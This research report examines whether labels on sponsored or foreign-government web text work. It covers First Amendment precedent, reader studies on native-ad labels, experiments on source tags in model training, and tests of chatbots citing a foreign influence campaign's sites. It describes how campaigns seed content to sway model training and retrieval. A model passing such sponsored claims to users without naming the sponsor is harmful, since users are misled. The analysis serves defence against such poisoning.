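Commercial disclosure rules are the easiest to defend. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to discipline a lawyer for advertising that clients who lost would owe no legal fees without mentioning that they might owe court costs. A state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement reasonably serves to prevent deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

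The Supreme Court limited compelled disclosure in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about Californian pregnancy centres that opposed abortion. California required licensed centres to post a notice about the state's free or cheap services, including abortion, and unlicensed centres to disclose that they had no licence. The Court found that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment. The first notice advertised someone else's services on a highly controversial subject. The second was factual, but California had not shown that the need for it was more than hypothetical, and the required wording, in as many as 13 languages, could drown out a centre's own message.

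Political writing has stronger protection, including a right to anonymity. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out leaflets against a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court struck down the law that required her name on them. Ohio had argued that names help voters judge a message and deter fraud. The Court replied that readers learn little from an unknown citizen's name, and that Ohio already had laws against election falsehoods. But in *Citizens United* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld a requirement that paid election adverts about candidates name their sponsor.

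The closest case on text from foreign governments is *Meese v. Keene* (1987). Barry Keene, a Californian state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain that the Justice Department had classified under FARA as "political propaganda". He argued that the term would damage his reputation. The Court upheld the classification, reasoning that Congress had used the term neutrally and that Keene could still show the films and add any explanation he liked. Keene challenged the term rather than an agent's duty to identify a client, so the ruling supports that duty only indirectly. Congress has since replaced the term with "informational materials" in the filing and labelling rules, which makes today's label easier to defend.

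### Three possible duties

Lawmakers could write a duty to label text aimed at AI training in at least three ways:

- Anyone who takes money to promote a product in such text must name the payer on the page.
- Anyone in the United States who publishes such text for a foreign government must name that government at the top of the page.
- Anyone who publishes text meant to influence a model must state that purpose and give their own name.

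The commercial duty would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, because a payer's name is factual, short and hard to call controversial. A company might object that a label can't prevent deception if no human reads it, and under *NIFLA* the government would need evidence of a real problem. Its evidence is better for retrieval than for training, where post-training removed most of the effect of small campaigns in experiments. But the government might not have to rely on deception alone. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld country-of-origin labels on meat, holding that *Zauderer* also covers disclosures that serve other purposes, and helping developers identify paid text could be one. Requiring the company to add that it wrote the page to influence AI would be riskier, because a company whose page has several purposes might sincerely dispute that description.

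The foreign-government duty also has a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. It would add little to what FARA already requires, apart from the label's position. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the serious objections would come from American agents and readers. *Meese* suggests that readers would still be free to receive the material and agents free to defend it. The duty would be easier to defend if it covered only people whom a government pays or directs, and not, for example, a blogger who writes at a British charity's request.

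The general duty would almost certainly fail in court. It would force McIntyre to sign her leaflet if she posted it online in the hope that chatbots would learn from it. Gwern, who writes under a pseudonym and wants models to train on that writing, would have to publish a real name or stop writing for models. Removing the name requirement would help, but the law would still compel unpaid political writers to describe their motives. A court would ask why the government couldn't use a narrower rule. A ban on posting the same argument on ten thousand pages under invented names would be easier to defend, because it would target deception about how many people hold a view without restricting a single anonymous writer.

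## Do sponsorship labels work on human readers?

American courts would probably uphold a law requiring companies to name who paid for a page, but the name helps only readers who notice and understand it. In two experiments with sponsored news articles, fewer than one reader in ten recognised a labelled advert as an advert. Labels slightly reduce trust on average, and there is little evidence that they change what people buy. In one large field experiment, labelled adverts brought in more customers than unlabelled ones.

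### What should a label do?

Most of this research builds on the persuasion knowledge model, which Friestad and Wright proposed in 1994. It holds that people learn over their lives how and why others try to persuade them, but can use this knowledge only when they recognise an attempt at persuasion. Recognition changes the meaning of a text, so that what looked like a reporter's article about mobile banking becomes a bank's sales pitch. Readers may then discount the article, argue with it or feel tricked, but recognition doesn't always lead to resistance, and they may also decide that the bank has a point.

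For a label to change behaviour in this way, a reader has to notice it, recognise the article as an advert, trust the article less and act on that lower trust. Many studies measure only one or two of these outcomes, so they can reach different conclusions about whether labels "work" without contradicting each other. The FTC staff guide to native advertising relies mostly on the later outcomes. It assumes that people who know something is an advert will probably weigh it differently and may choose not to read it.

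### Do readers notice labels and understand them?

Wojdynski and Evans (2016) found in two experiments that a label's wording and position both matter. In the first, 242 American adults read a news page with two stories, one of which was an advert shown in 12 versions with different labels. Only 17 people, or 7%, recognised the advert, according to Brandknew's *Consumers Can't Tell Native Ads From Editorial Content*. Netimperative reported that readers were seven times more likely to recognise it if the label said "advertising" or "sponsored content" than if it said "brand voice" or "presented by". That ratio is probably imprecise, since so few people recognised the advert.

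The researchers also tracked readers' eyes. 40% of readers looked at a label at the top of the page, compared with 60% for one at the bottom and 90% for one in an outlined box in the middle of the story. This helps explain why more people recognised the advert when the label was in the middle or at the bottom. Readers probably start at the headline and skip whatever is above it.

This result counts against any rule that would put a foreign government's name at the top of the page, since more readers might notice a box partway down. It gives little support to notices at the foot of the page, such as Clock Tower X's, because people in an eye-tracking experiment are more likely to reach the end of an article than people browsing at home.

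In *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018) tested labels on a representative sample of 800 American adults. Most of them read a 515-word article about mobile banking, based on a real advert for Bank of America. The article appeared on a page from Vox or, depending on the reader's politics, the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. The label used one of three wordings, in small pale grey letters or in large letters on a red background, with or without the bank's logo. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the page had contained any advertising and, if so, where it was and why they thought so.

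Only 9% of those who read the sponsored article identified it as advertising. The rate was 3.4% with the label "partner content", 9.8% with "sponsored content" and 12.0% with "paid advertisement from" the bank. The red background raised recognition from 5.5% to 11.0%, and the logo may have helped a little. Younger and better-educated readers were more likely to recognize the advertising. Each figure is an average over the other features, so recognition was presumably above 12% when the clearest wording appeared on the red background, but most readers would still not have recognized the article as advertising.

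Other studies report higher figures, partly because they ask different questions. In *Going Native* (Hyman, Franklyn and colleagues, 2017), 37% of respondents thought that examples of native advertising were paid content, compared with 81% for ordinary adverts. Modest changes to the labels raised the figure for native advertising, but not to the level of ordinary adverts. *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception* (Sahni and Nair, 2016) describes a survey by Hoofnagle and Meleshinsky in which 27% of 598 people thought a reporter or editor had written an article marked "sponsored content". The other 73% did not necessarily recognise it as an advert, so this result is not directly comparable with a 9% recognition rate.

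The 9% figure may be too low. Almost half of Amazeen and Wojdynski's participants said the page contained advertising, and some may have understood the question to mean only banners. But asking readers whether a particular article is paid content gives them a hint they wouldn't get at home, so the low figures are probably closer to the truth for ordinary reading. Amazeen writes in Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* that studies of digital news typically find that fewer than one in four readers recognize paid content.

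Boerman and Van Reijmersdal's *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* reviewed 21 studies and also found that few people noticed the labels, but those who did started to think of the content as persuasion. Labels therefore fail mainly because people overlook or misunderstand them.

### Do readers trust labelled content less?

Readers who recognise an advert tend to trust its publisher less. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, people who recognised the advert rated the publisher's credibility at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.5 among those who didn't. A separate group, who read the same article under a reporter's byline with an ordinary advert beside it, rated the publisher at 4.4. An earlier study by Amazeen and Muddiman had found that online-only outlets lost more credibility, but in this experiment the difference between a well-known newspaper and Vox, an online-only outlet,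 was not significant. One reason may be that only 40% of readers could identify the newspaper that had published the article, and only 27% could identify Vox.

The evidence on trust is limited because only about 65 people recognised the advert. The researchers also could not control who recognised it, although they assigned the labels at random. Those who did recognise it had more education on average and may already have been more critical of publishers.

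*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by combining only studies that compared people who saw a label with people who saw none. It covers 61 papers about sponsored articles, blogs, television programmes and other media, and leaves out experiments like Wojdynski and Evans's, which compared labels only with one another.

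The table gives the average correlation between a label and each outcome. A correlation of 0 means the label made no difference, and 1 or −1 means it completely determined the outcome. The last two columns roughly convert each correlation into percentages, assuming that half of all readers scored high on each outcome.

| Outcome | Correlation with a label | High scorers without a label | High scorers with a label |
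|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.26 | 37% | 63% |
| Understanding that it aims to persuade | 0.26 | 37% | 63% |
| Resisting the message | 0.11 | 44% | 56% |
| Finding the message or source credible | −0.13 | 57% | 43% |
| Liking the brand | −0.11 | 55% | 45% |
| Intending to buy or otherwise act | −0.02 (not significant) | 51% | 49% |

Labels clearly help people recognise adverts. They also reduce credibility, but that effect is about half as large, and they hardly change people's intentions. These are averages, and the results vary widely between studies.

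Eisend and colleagues also modelled how the outcomes affect one another. People who only recognised an advert remembered the brand better and liked it no less, while those who understood that someone was trying to persuade them liked it less. The model combines correlations from different studies, so it is suggestive rather than conclusive. It does fit everyday experience, since most people know that a film poster is an advert and still go to see the film.

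Different wording may help with different steps. Labels that contained the word "advertising" had about twice as large an effect on recognition as labels without it. Labels that mentioned an intention to persuade had about twice as large an effect on understanding as labels that didn't, though only six results support that comparison. A page that stated "we published this to influence AI systems" might make readers more wary than one that gave only the payer's name, which is all that most of the American rules require.

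Timing seems to matter too. Labels that people saw after the content had a strong negative effect on credibility (−0.42), while earlier labels had almost none. Readers who find out late may feel tricked. This comparison is mostly between different studies, so differences in products or media might explain some of the gap. Together with the eye-tracking results, it suggests that fewer people see a notice at the end of an article than one in the middle, but that it affects those who see it more strongly.

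Labels improved adults' recognition of advertising (0.30) but did almost nothing for children and adolescents (0.02), who probably need the most help. They also reduced the sponsor's credibility more in American samples than elsewhere. The harm to brands shrank over the years, perhaps because audiences had got used to labels, but the effect on recognition did not fade.

### Do readers act differently?

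The intentions in the meta-analysis are mostly what people told researchers they would do. Studies of actual behaviour are rarer, and the best ones concern search results rather than articles. Sahni and Nair describe an experiment by Edelman and Gilchrist in which 723 people searched the web through a window that changed the label on adverts. Adverts labelled "Paid Advertisement" got about a quarter fewer clicks than those labelled "Sponsored links" or "Ads".

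But fewer clicks don't necessarily mean fewer sales. Sahni and Nair tracked what users did beyond the first click in an experiment with Zomato, a restaurant search app. It ran for about six weeks in 2014 and involved 265,975 people, mostly in large cities in South Asia and the Middle East. Some users saw no adverts. Others saw adverts as extra restaurant listings, which had either no label, a small label saying "Ad" or "Sponsored", or the same label and a bright highlight around the listing. The researchers recorded whether users opened a restaurant's page and whether they tapped the button to call it.

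Sahni and Nair reasoned that users who see ordinary labels should behave like users who see no label if the labels fail to inform them, and like users who see highlighted labels if the labels succeed. The call rate was 0.031% for unlabelled adverts, 0.060% for adverts with ordinary labels and 0.051% for those with highlighted labels. They concluded that ordinary labels were enough and found no evidence of deception. The published version, *Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception* (2020), reaches the same conclusion.

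These rates depend on very few callers. In a group of 44,000 users, they amount to about 14 callers without a label and 26 with an ordinary one. That difference is statistically significant, but the comparison with highlighted adverts is much less precise. On Sahni and Nair's figures, the experiment could have missed a 40% drop in calls caused by highlighting. It is therefore better evidence that labels don't hurt restaurants than that everyone understood them.

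Users did not seem easy to trick, though. About 85% of those who reached a restaurant's page through its advert then looked at other restaurants, compared with 73% of those who came through an ordinary listing. Nearly all the extra calls came from people who saw the advert, kept browsing and later opened the restaurant's ordinary listing. Surveys had suggested that people understood less. In one that Sahni and Nair cite, only 42% of respondents understood the difference between sponsored and unsponsored search results.

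More recent evidence also suggests small effects on behaviour. MediaCat's *Study: Disclosure doesn't damage social media ads* reports that a 2025 meta-analysis found "no significant effects for sponsorship disclosure". Lindquist's (2026) master's thesis, *The Perception of Advertising Disclosures from Social Media Influencers*, found that the level of disclosure made no significant difference to young adults' attitudes or intentions to buy. One thesis is weak evidence, but its explanation, that young adults are used to such adverts, is consistent with the fading damage to brands in the older studies.

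The Zomato result may not apply to news. An advert for a nearby restaurant is useful to someone looking for dinner, whereas people read the news for an independent account, and a hidden sponsor defeats that purpose. Sahni and Nair warn that readers may respond differently to paid articles on news sites. The outcomes also differ, because a person can think less of a newspaper for publishing a bank's article and still open an account with the bank.

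### Can a label help the sponsor or its rivals?

On Zomato, unlabelled adverts brought more people to a restaurant's page but produced almost no more calls than no advert at all (0.031% against 0.030%). Adverts increased calls only when they were labelled. Sahni and Nair explain this through signalling, the idea that customers infer something about a product from the fact that its seller pays to advertise it. A restaurant that expects diners to return can afford to advertise, so a diner may reasonably take the word "Ad" as a sign of confidence. In a summary for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2016), they concluded that this kind of advertising helps consumers, advertisers and platforms.

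Other evidence hints at a similar effect. In the meta-analysis by Eisend and colleagues, labels that used the word "advertising" did not reduce credibility, while other labels did. That finding comes from only six results, but it suggests that readers object less when a sponsor is open about advertising. An influencer marketing trade body and the analytics firm HypeAuditor told MediaCat that viewers treat disclosure as a sign of legitimacy, though both have an interest in saying so.

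A mattress company might therefore lose less by labelling its articles than it fears. It might even gain if the label names it, because the meta-analysis found that people were more likely to remember a brand named on the label. The argument is much weaker for a government, because Israel's spending on the Hanover Institute suggests only that it cares what Americans think, whereas a restaurant's spending suggests that it expects satisfied customers.

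If most paid articles carry a label, readers may also start to assume that unlabeled articles are independent. Honest sponsors would then lose credibility, while covert publishers such as the Pravda network would gain some. The danger would be greatest if labels were common enough for readers to rely on but many sponsors still ignored the rule.

The experiments described here did not test this directly, and the nearest evidence is mixed. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's study, people who recognised the advert rated their warmth towards journalism in general at 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 51 among those who didn't. The researchers suggest that people who can spot fake journalism value the real thing more. It is just as possible that people who already valued journalism read more carefully. Amazeen and Wojdynski also cite an experiment by Iversen and Knudsen, in which a labelled, article-style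 political advert reduced people's trust in the political news they read afterwards. The label seems to have made those readers more suspicious of unlabelled articles.

That result matters more for political text like the Hanover Institute's. If labels make readers distrust the news in general, labeling propaganda could partly serve the propagandist's aims.

### Do labels that name an AI as the author help?

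Much text aimed at AI training is AI-generated, and some lawmakers want labels on all AI-generated content. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) describes a test of such labels on more than 1,500 Americans. Each person read a policy argument written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example in favour of paying college athletes or against geoengineering. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it.

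Participants tended to believe the labels, but this made no significant difference to how far the argument changed their views. It also did not affect how accurate they thought the argument was or whether they intended to share it. The result held across political parties and all four policy topics.

Few people have firm opinions on the topics used, and both labels described the author as an expert, which may have offset some distrust of AI. The more important limitation for sponsored text is that the label gave no information about anyone's motive. Learning that software wrote an argument for paying athletes gives readers no particular reason to think it one-sided, but they have one if they learn that the athletes' union paid for it. Labels seem to reduce trust mainly when people understand that someone wants to persuade them, so the Stanford result is unsurprising and doesn't show that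 a sponsor's name would have as little effect.

Under a rule that required only an AI label, the Hanover Institute's readers would therefore learn that AI probably wrote the reports, but not who paid for them, which would be more useful to know.

### What if the reader sees only a chatbot's answer?

None of these studies tested people who received a sponsor's message through a chatbot. They never see the label on the original page, so it could protect them only if the chatbot repeated it, as some chatbots already do for Clock Tower X's pages.

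Readers in the experiments overlooked labels at the edges of a page, so a chatbot's sponsorship notice would probably work better in the sentence that contains the claim than in a link below the answer. The wording should be as plain as "Bank of America paid for this article". Naming only the website would not be enough, since most people in Amazeen and Wojdynski's study could not say which outlet they had just read.

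It is harder to predict how much people would discount such an answer. In the experiments, a label applied to one article from one sponsor. A chatbot may combine ten pages, one of them paid for, and its user would have to guess how much that page had influenced the answer. The user might also trust the chatbot itself less. News publishers lost credibility when readers recognised an advert, and developers might fear the same if their chatbots kept mentioning sponsors. The Zomato result suggests that this fear could be exaggerated for shopping questions, because someone asking a chatbot to recommend a mattress is more like a person looking for a restaurant than a person reading the news.

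When a model has learned from paid content in training, its answers usually contain no particular sentence to label. A developer could warn users that the model may have learned from such content, but the warning would apply equally to every answer. Because it wouldn't identify a sponsor or a claim, users would have little basis for trusting one answer less than another.

A label on the page could still protect chatbot users indirectly if a few attentive people read it. In January 2013 The Atlantic published an article on its website that praised the Church of Scientology's "milestone year". Only a small yellow label saying "Sponsor Content" identified it as an advert, as Hyman and colleagues recount. Most readers in an experiment would probably have missed that label, but enough people objected that the magazine withdrew the article, apologised and tightened its rules. A site with a few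 hundred visitors a month has far fewer chances of being caught this way, though one of them may be a journalist.

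## Do labels change what a model learns or tells its users?

A label on a web page does little to a model by itself. In experiments, models learned to rely less on text with a particular tag only after their training data showed that the tag went with wrong answers. Models that read a weak source while answering often repeat it, even when told to ignore it. Chatbots differ in whether they pass on a sponsor's name. When Drop Site News asked five chatbots about one of Clock Tower X's sites in July 2026, three mentioned Israel's role.

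### Can a model learn to discount labelled text?

A language model trains by predicting the next word fragment in a document. If it trains on a mattress review headed "sponsored", it learns what kind of prose tends to follow that heading, and it also becomes slightly more likely to repeat the praise. A person who sees the heading may trust the review less, but the model learns to do the same only if discounting such reviews helps it predict other documents.

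Krasheninnikov et al. (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, built a dataset in which labels helped predict whether a statement agreed with other documents. They further trained an open model with 2.8 billion parameters on facts about famous people, with most names replaced by random aliases. Some documents were questions and answers about an alias, for example that "xyz" was a queen, and others were definitions, such as that xyz was Cleopatra. Each definition carried one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the questions and answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might state that "abc" was Socrates when, according to other documents, abc lived in Britain.

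The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with no questions and answers to check them against. All the new definitions were correct. A third carried the reliable tag, a third the unreliable one, and a third a tag the model had never seen. The model answered questions about the aliases with the reliable tag better than questions about those with the unreliable one. The earlier documents had taught it to learn more from definitions with the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. It grew with model size and shrank when the model processed more documents at once, so its strength in a commercial model is hard to predict.

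The tags' effect on learning depended on how consistently they matched the facts. When each tag went with correct definitions half the time, the tags had no effect. When the match was 95%, the tag affected learning more than the definition's accuracy did, and the model learned wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag.

Two other results cast doubt on whether a sponsorship label would work this way. When the researchers asked directly who an alias was, the model did better on aliases defined with the new tag than on those defined with the reliable tag. They could not explain this, and the result did not hold when they trained the model on all the documents together. If it did hold more widely, a publisher whose label models had learned to discount might get around this by rewording the label. In a side experiment, even a plain denial did not reliably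 stop the model from absorbing what was denied. The researchers skipped the first stage and used the ordinary words "is" and "is not" as tags. When asked for the name, the model linked it to the alias more strongly after "is" than after "is not", but the wording made no such difference to its answers about the person's life.

### Does it help to show a model where text comes from?

A more practical reason for developers to keep source information is that it may make training cheaper. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They trained the model to predict the text but not the domain. They left the domains out for the last 10% of training because users' questions arrive without them.

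A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training on the same amount of text. Ordinary training needed 50% more text to reach 56.7%, so the method reduced the text needed by a third. The final phase without domains was essential, since a model that saw domains throughout training scored only 50.3%.

Replacing each domain with a random string gave the same score, so the benefit seems to come from marking which documents belong together, not from what the domain means. This is encouraging for a sponsorship tag, which could be any fixed code. Unlike a domain, a shared tag would also group the pages of a new site, such as the Hanover Institute's, with those of other sponsors, even though the site's domain is new to the model.

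Gao and colleagues also found that putting a web domain before a question changes the answer. Their model got 60.9% of commonsense questions right when the address of a trivia site came first, compared with 53.6% for the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Putting Wikipedia's address first made toxic output several times less likely than in an ordinary model. A developer whose training data carried sponsorship tags might similarly put "not sponsored" before every question. The model would only have to learn how paid text differs from other text, not to treat it as less reliable.

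Later studies are less encouraging. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (*URLs Help, Topics Guide*, 2025) trained a model of similar size on 100 billion tokens and confirmed that full web addresses speed up learning. With five worked examples before each test question, the model matched ordinary training after 60 billion tokens. Without the examples, it scored 46.9%, practically the same as the 46.7% from ordinary training. Fan and colleagues also could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method, perhaps because they used different data and tests.

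Fan and colleagues also tried giving the model a quality score from 0 to 5 for each document. This is the closest thing they tested to a sponsorship label, because it describes a document's worth and not just its source. The score did not speed up training. Using it together with the web address removed the address's benefit and left the model slightly worse than an ordinary one. These tests measured general knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether the model trusted low-scoring documents less.

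Training with labels can make a model worse at completing short unlabelled text. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of symbols generated by artificial grammars, and labelled half the strings with the rules behind them. They then asked the models to complete unlabelled strings. Given the first five symbols, a model trained without labels produced a grammatical string 81% of the time, while one trained with full labels never did. Given 25 symbols, the two did about equally well (82% and 83%). The model trained with labels had come to depend on them, and needed much more text to work out the rules.

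Artificial grammars are very different from web text, but the same thing could happen with sponsorship. If honest sponsors' pages always carry a tag in the training data, a model may become worse at recognising paid text by its style, which is the only clue a covert publisher leaves.

### What would a "sponsored" tag need?

None of these experiments used a sponsorship label, but they suggest what one would need to work. The label would have to reach the training text in a fixed form, probably at the start of each document. Enough sponsors would have to use it honestly for the model to learn what it means. The developer would also have to leave the label off some of the text and check that any effect survives post-training, which Gao and colleagues did not study.

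It would be harder to teach the model to discount the tagged text. In the alias experiment, other documents contradicted every definition with the unreliable tag. Paid articles often contain true but selectively chosen statements, which the rest of the corpus may not contradict. The 500 mattress reviews from the earlier example would even support one another, so a model trained on them could learn to rely more on text tagged "sponsored" because it predicts other documents very well. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of a similar danger from conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings, which are so widespread that documents repeating them may seem to confirm one another.

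A developer could avoid this by writing its own training examples in which tagged claims turn out to be one-sided. It could also use the tag to remove paid pages before training, which would be simpler and would not depend on what the model learns.

Silverbook's AI-novels project has tried a distinct marker, though for almost the opposite purpose. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook described a plan to write stories about "❖", a new kind of synthetic angel, train a model on them, and then tell the model "you are a ❖". The aim was to get around existing fiction about treacherous AIs instead of outweighing it. According to the progress report *Special Persona Training*, the project generated 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each. They use the placeholder "XXF" for the angels so that other researchers can substitute any symbol.

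The research group Geodesic tested the idea and got mildly positive results. Dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better than stories. According to the report, this exact method probably doesn't have much use, because telling a deployed model that it is an angel might confuse it.

Unlike a disclosure, this marker strengthens the text's influence and names a character in the stories rather than the people who wrote them. But both would depend on a model attaching a meaning to a symbol, and the project found that symbols usually already have other associations. In the discussion of its earlier report, *Silicon Morality Plays*, a participant complained that it was hard to find "truly unladen symbols". The word "sponsored" has the same problem, since it also appears in articles about athletes, concerts and bills in parliament.

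### Do models discount a weak source in front of them?

When a model retrieves a page, its input includes the text and may also include the page's address and label. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, measured whether models use such information. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so a model could not answer from memory, and had GPT-4o write about them in the style of several sources, from the Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and anonymous rants. Each document came with a web address, or "unknown" for the rants, and they instructed the model to ignore untrustworthy sources.

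The test had three tasks. In the first, only a weak source contained the answer, and the model was supposed to say it didn't know. In the second, a weak source contradicted a good one. In the third, the model had to write a summary without using anything from the weak source. The table shows how often four models failed when the weak source was fan fiction and any good source was Britannica.

| Model | Fan fiction is the only source | Fan fiction contradicts Britannica | Summary uses the fan fiction |
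|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

All the models ranked the sources correctly when asked, and the three that reason before answering usually sided with Britannica. But the models often failed to act on that judgment when nothing contradicted the weak source. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that fan fiction is "not a factual source", then included in its summary a grant programme that only the fan fiction mentioned.

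This pattern fits the evidence on data voids. A model may well repeat a sponsored page, whether or not it is labeled, if no other page covers the subject. If a better source contradicts the page, the model will probably follow that source instead.

Imitating a respectable source also seems to help an unreliable one. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the contradiction task with real articles, pairing Reuters reports with similar stories from unreliable news sites and inserting a trivial detail that differed between the two, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 24% of the time, compared with an average of about 9% on the invented documents, though many of its failures were refusals to choose. The researchers think the similar writing styles made the sources harder to tell apart. A site like the Hanover Institute's, with its footnotes and methodology sections, would have the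 same advantage.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The test also used addresses that most people would recognise as weak, so it doesn't show how a model treats a professional-looking page with a sponsor's name at the bottom.

In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labelled retrieved documents as having high, medium or low credibility and asked models to answer questions from them. One set had 480 multiple-choice questions about news, each with four options. Its documents included real articles from reputable outlets and fake articles marked as having low source reliability. Between half and three quarters of the documents were fake.

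Without labels, ChatGPT answered 23.1% of these questions correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Labels raised its score to 40.8%, but the same labels lowered the score of Llama 2 70B, an open model, from 43.0% to 27.9%. The researchers then trained smaller models on about 15,000 examples that explained how to use the labels. The best of them, with 7 billion parameters, scored 61.3%, compared with 31.5% for an ordinary model from the same family given the same labels. These models are old, but the result suggests that training a model to use a label may matter more than the label's wording.

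Software can also act on a label before the model reads anything. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each page's relevance to a question by a weight for its type of source. The weights ranged from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research to 0.30 for AI-generated text. In a collection of 120 health documents, the share of relevant pages among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. The share of planted misleading pages fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the ten questions. With so few questions, these figures are a rough guide.

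Misleading pages were harder to demote when their source labels had been falsely upgraded. Accurate labels can also cause errors in such a system if they describe the wrong thing. The system gives government sources a weight of 0.90, which makes sense for a health agency's advice. It would give the same weight to a page that Clock Tower X truthfully labelled as coming from a government, although the sponsor's identity is a reason for caution.

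### Do chatbots tell users who paid?

The most direct evidence on this question is a test by Drop Site, reported in an article that the Quincy Institute also published. Drop Site asked chatbots about the latest news from Paxpoint.org, whose pages name Israel at the bottom. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini flagged the site as part of an Israeli influence operation, but Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot did not.

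This question was easy because it named the site, which prompted the chatbot to describe it. People more often ask about a subject. When Drop Site asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, the chatbot answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia.org, another Clock Tower X site, as its top source. Copilot also cited the firm's sites, and these were the two chatbots that had failed to flag the sponsor.

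It isn't clear that the label caused the three successes. By July 2026, journalists had been writing about Clock Tower X for months, so a chatbot could have learned about the sponsor from a news story rather than from the label at the foot of the page. A test to separate the two explanations would need to use a site that no journalist had covered, put the label on only some copies of its pages, and ask each question several times.

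Wider tests of chatbots mostly measure whether they correct false claims, not whether they disclose who sponsored them. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) reports on questions that the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. But a chatbot can correct a false claim without mentioning who paid to spread it. When the claims are accurate and only the selection is slanted, there may be nothing to correct, and the user needs to know the sponsor's name. Grok's replies about Entorno Diario, for example, never mentioned its government sponsor.

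Other tests check whether a chatbot uses a sponsored site at all. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* reports that Piro's own tests found ChatGPT and other models drawing on the Hanover Institute's articles. Novara Media ran similar tests on ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, and none of them used the institute as a source. Piro had a commercial interest in finding success, but both sets of results could be accurate, because search results change and the site attracted hostile coverage within days of its launch.

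When a chatbot repeats something from its training, it can't go back to the source page to check for a sponsor. Even a model that had learned to discount tagged text might be unable to tell the user why. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a simple classifier to check whether their model's internal activity recorded which tag had come with an alias's definition. They found a record when the tag came between the alias and the name, but not when it came before the alias, as in their main experiment. A label at the top of a page might therefore affect what a model learns without leaving a record that the model could report.

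Developers could try to train that ability directly. Gao and colleagues describe an earlier project by Khalifa and colleagues, who added an identifier to the end of each training document so that the model could name the source of what it had learned. A sponsor's name could go in the same place. But Ahdritz and Kleiman describe the models from this line of work as small proofs of concept without modern post-training, so developers are not yet close to a commercial chatbot that can name the sponsors in its training data.

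## Can technical standards carry the label?

A sponsor's name can affect a model only if it appears in the model's training text. Several technical standards already attach machine-readable information to web content, but none in wide use requires a publisher to record who paid for a text or why it was written. At least one, C2PA, can record a sponsor's name. However, most machine-readable labels are in a page's code, which text extraction discards. An ordinary sentence in the article naming the sponsor is therefore more likely to reach a training corpus than a machine-readable label.

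### Origin and edits

The most developed standard for recording where content came from is *Content Credentials*, a specification from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It describes how to store information about a file in a manifest, a signed record that anyone can check cryptographically. The manifest either travels with the file or is stored elsewhere and points to it.

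To make a manifest, software lists statements about the file, such as which program produced it and whether AI generated any part. It then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and signs the statements and the hash with a private key. Another program can use the matching public certificate to check who signed the manifest and whether the content has changed since.

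According to *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft add-on to the standard, the signature on a manifest belongs to the company whose software or hardware made the manifest, not to the author. The add-on lets a named person or organisation, which could be a sponsor, prove that they control a digital identity and record their role in making the content.

Text often lacks the obvious places to store a manifest that photographs and videos have. C2PA 2.4 offers three methods, and Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* provides working code for them. For a web page, the manifest or a link to it goes into the head, a part of the page's code that visitors don't see. For formats such as Markdown or program code, it goes into a comment. For plain text, the software converts the manifest into invisible characters and adds them to the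 end.

These characters are variation selectors, which normally control which version of a symbol a computer displays. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can encode any file with them. They stay in place when someone copies and pastes the whole text. Before calculating the hash, the software removes them and converts the visible text to a standard encoding, because copying can change how a computer stores accented letters. *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for a library that does this, notes that the specification reserves the method for cases where no other is feasible.

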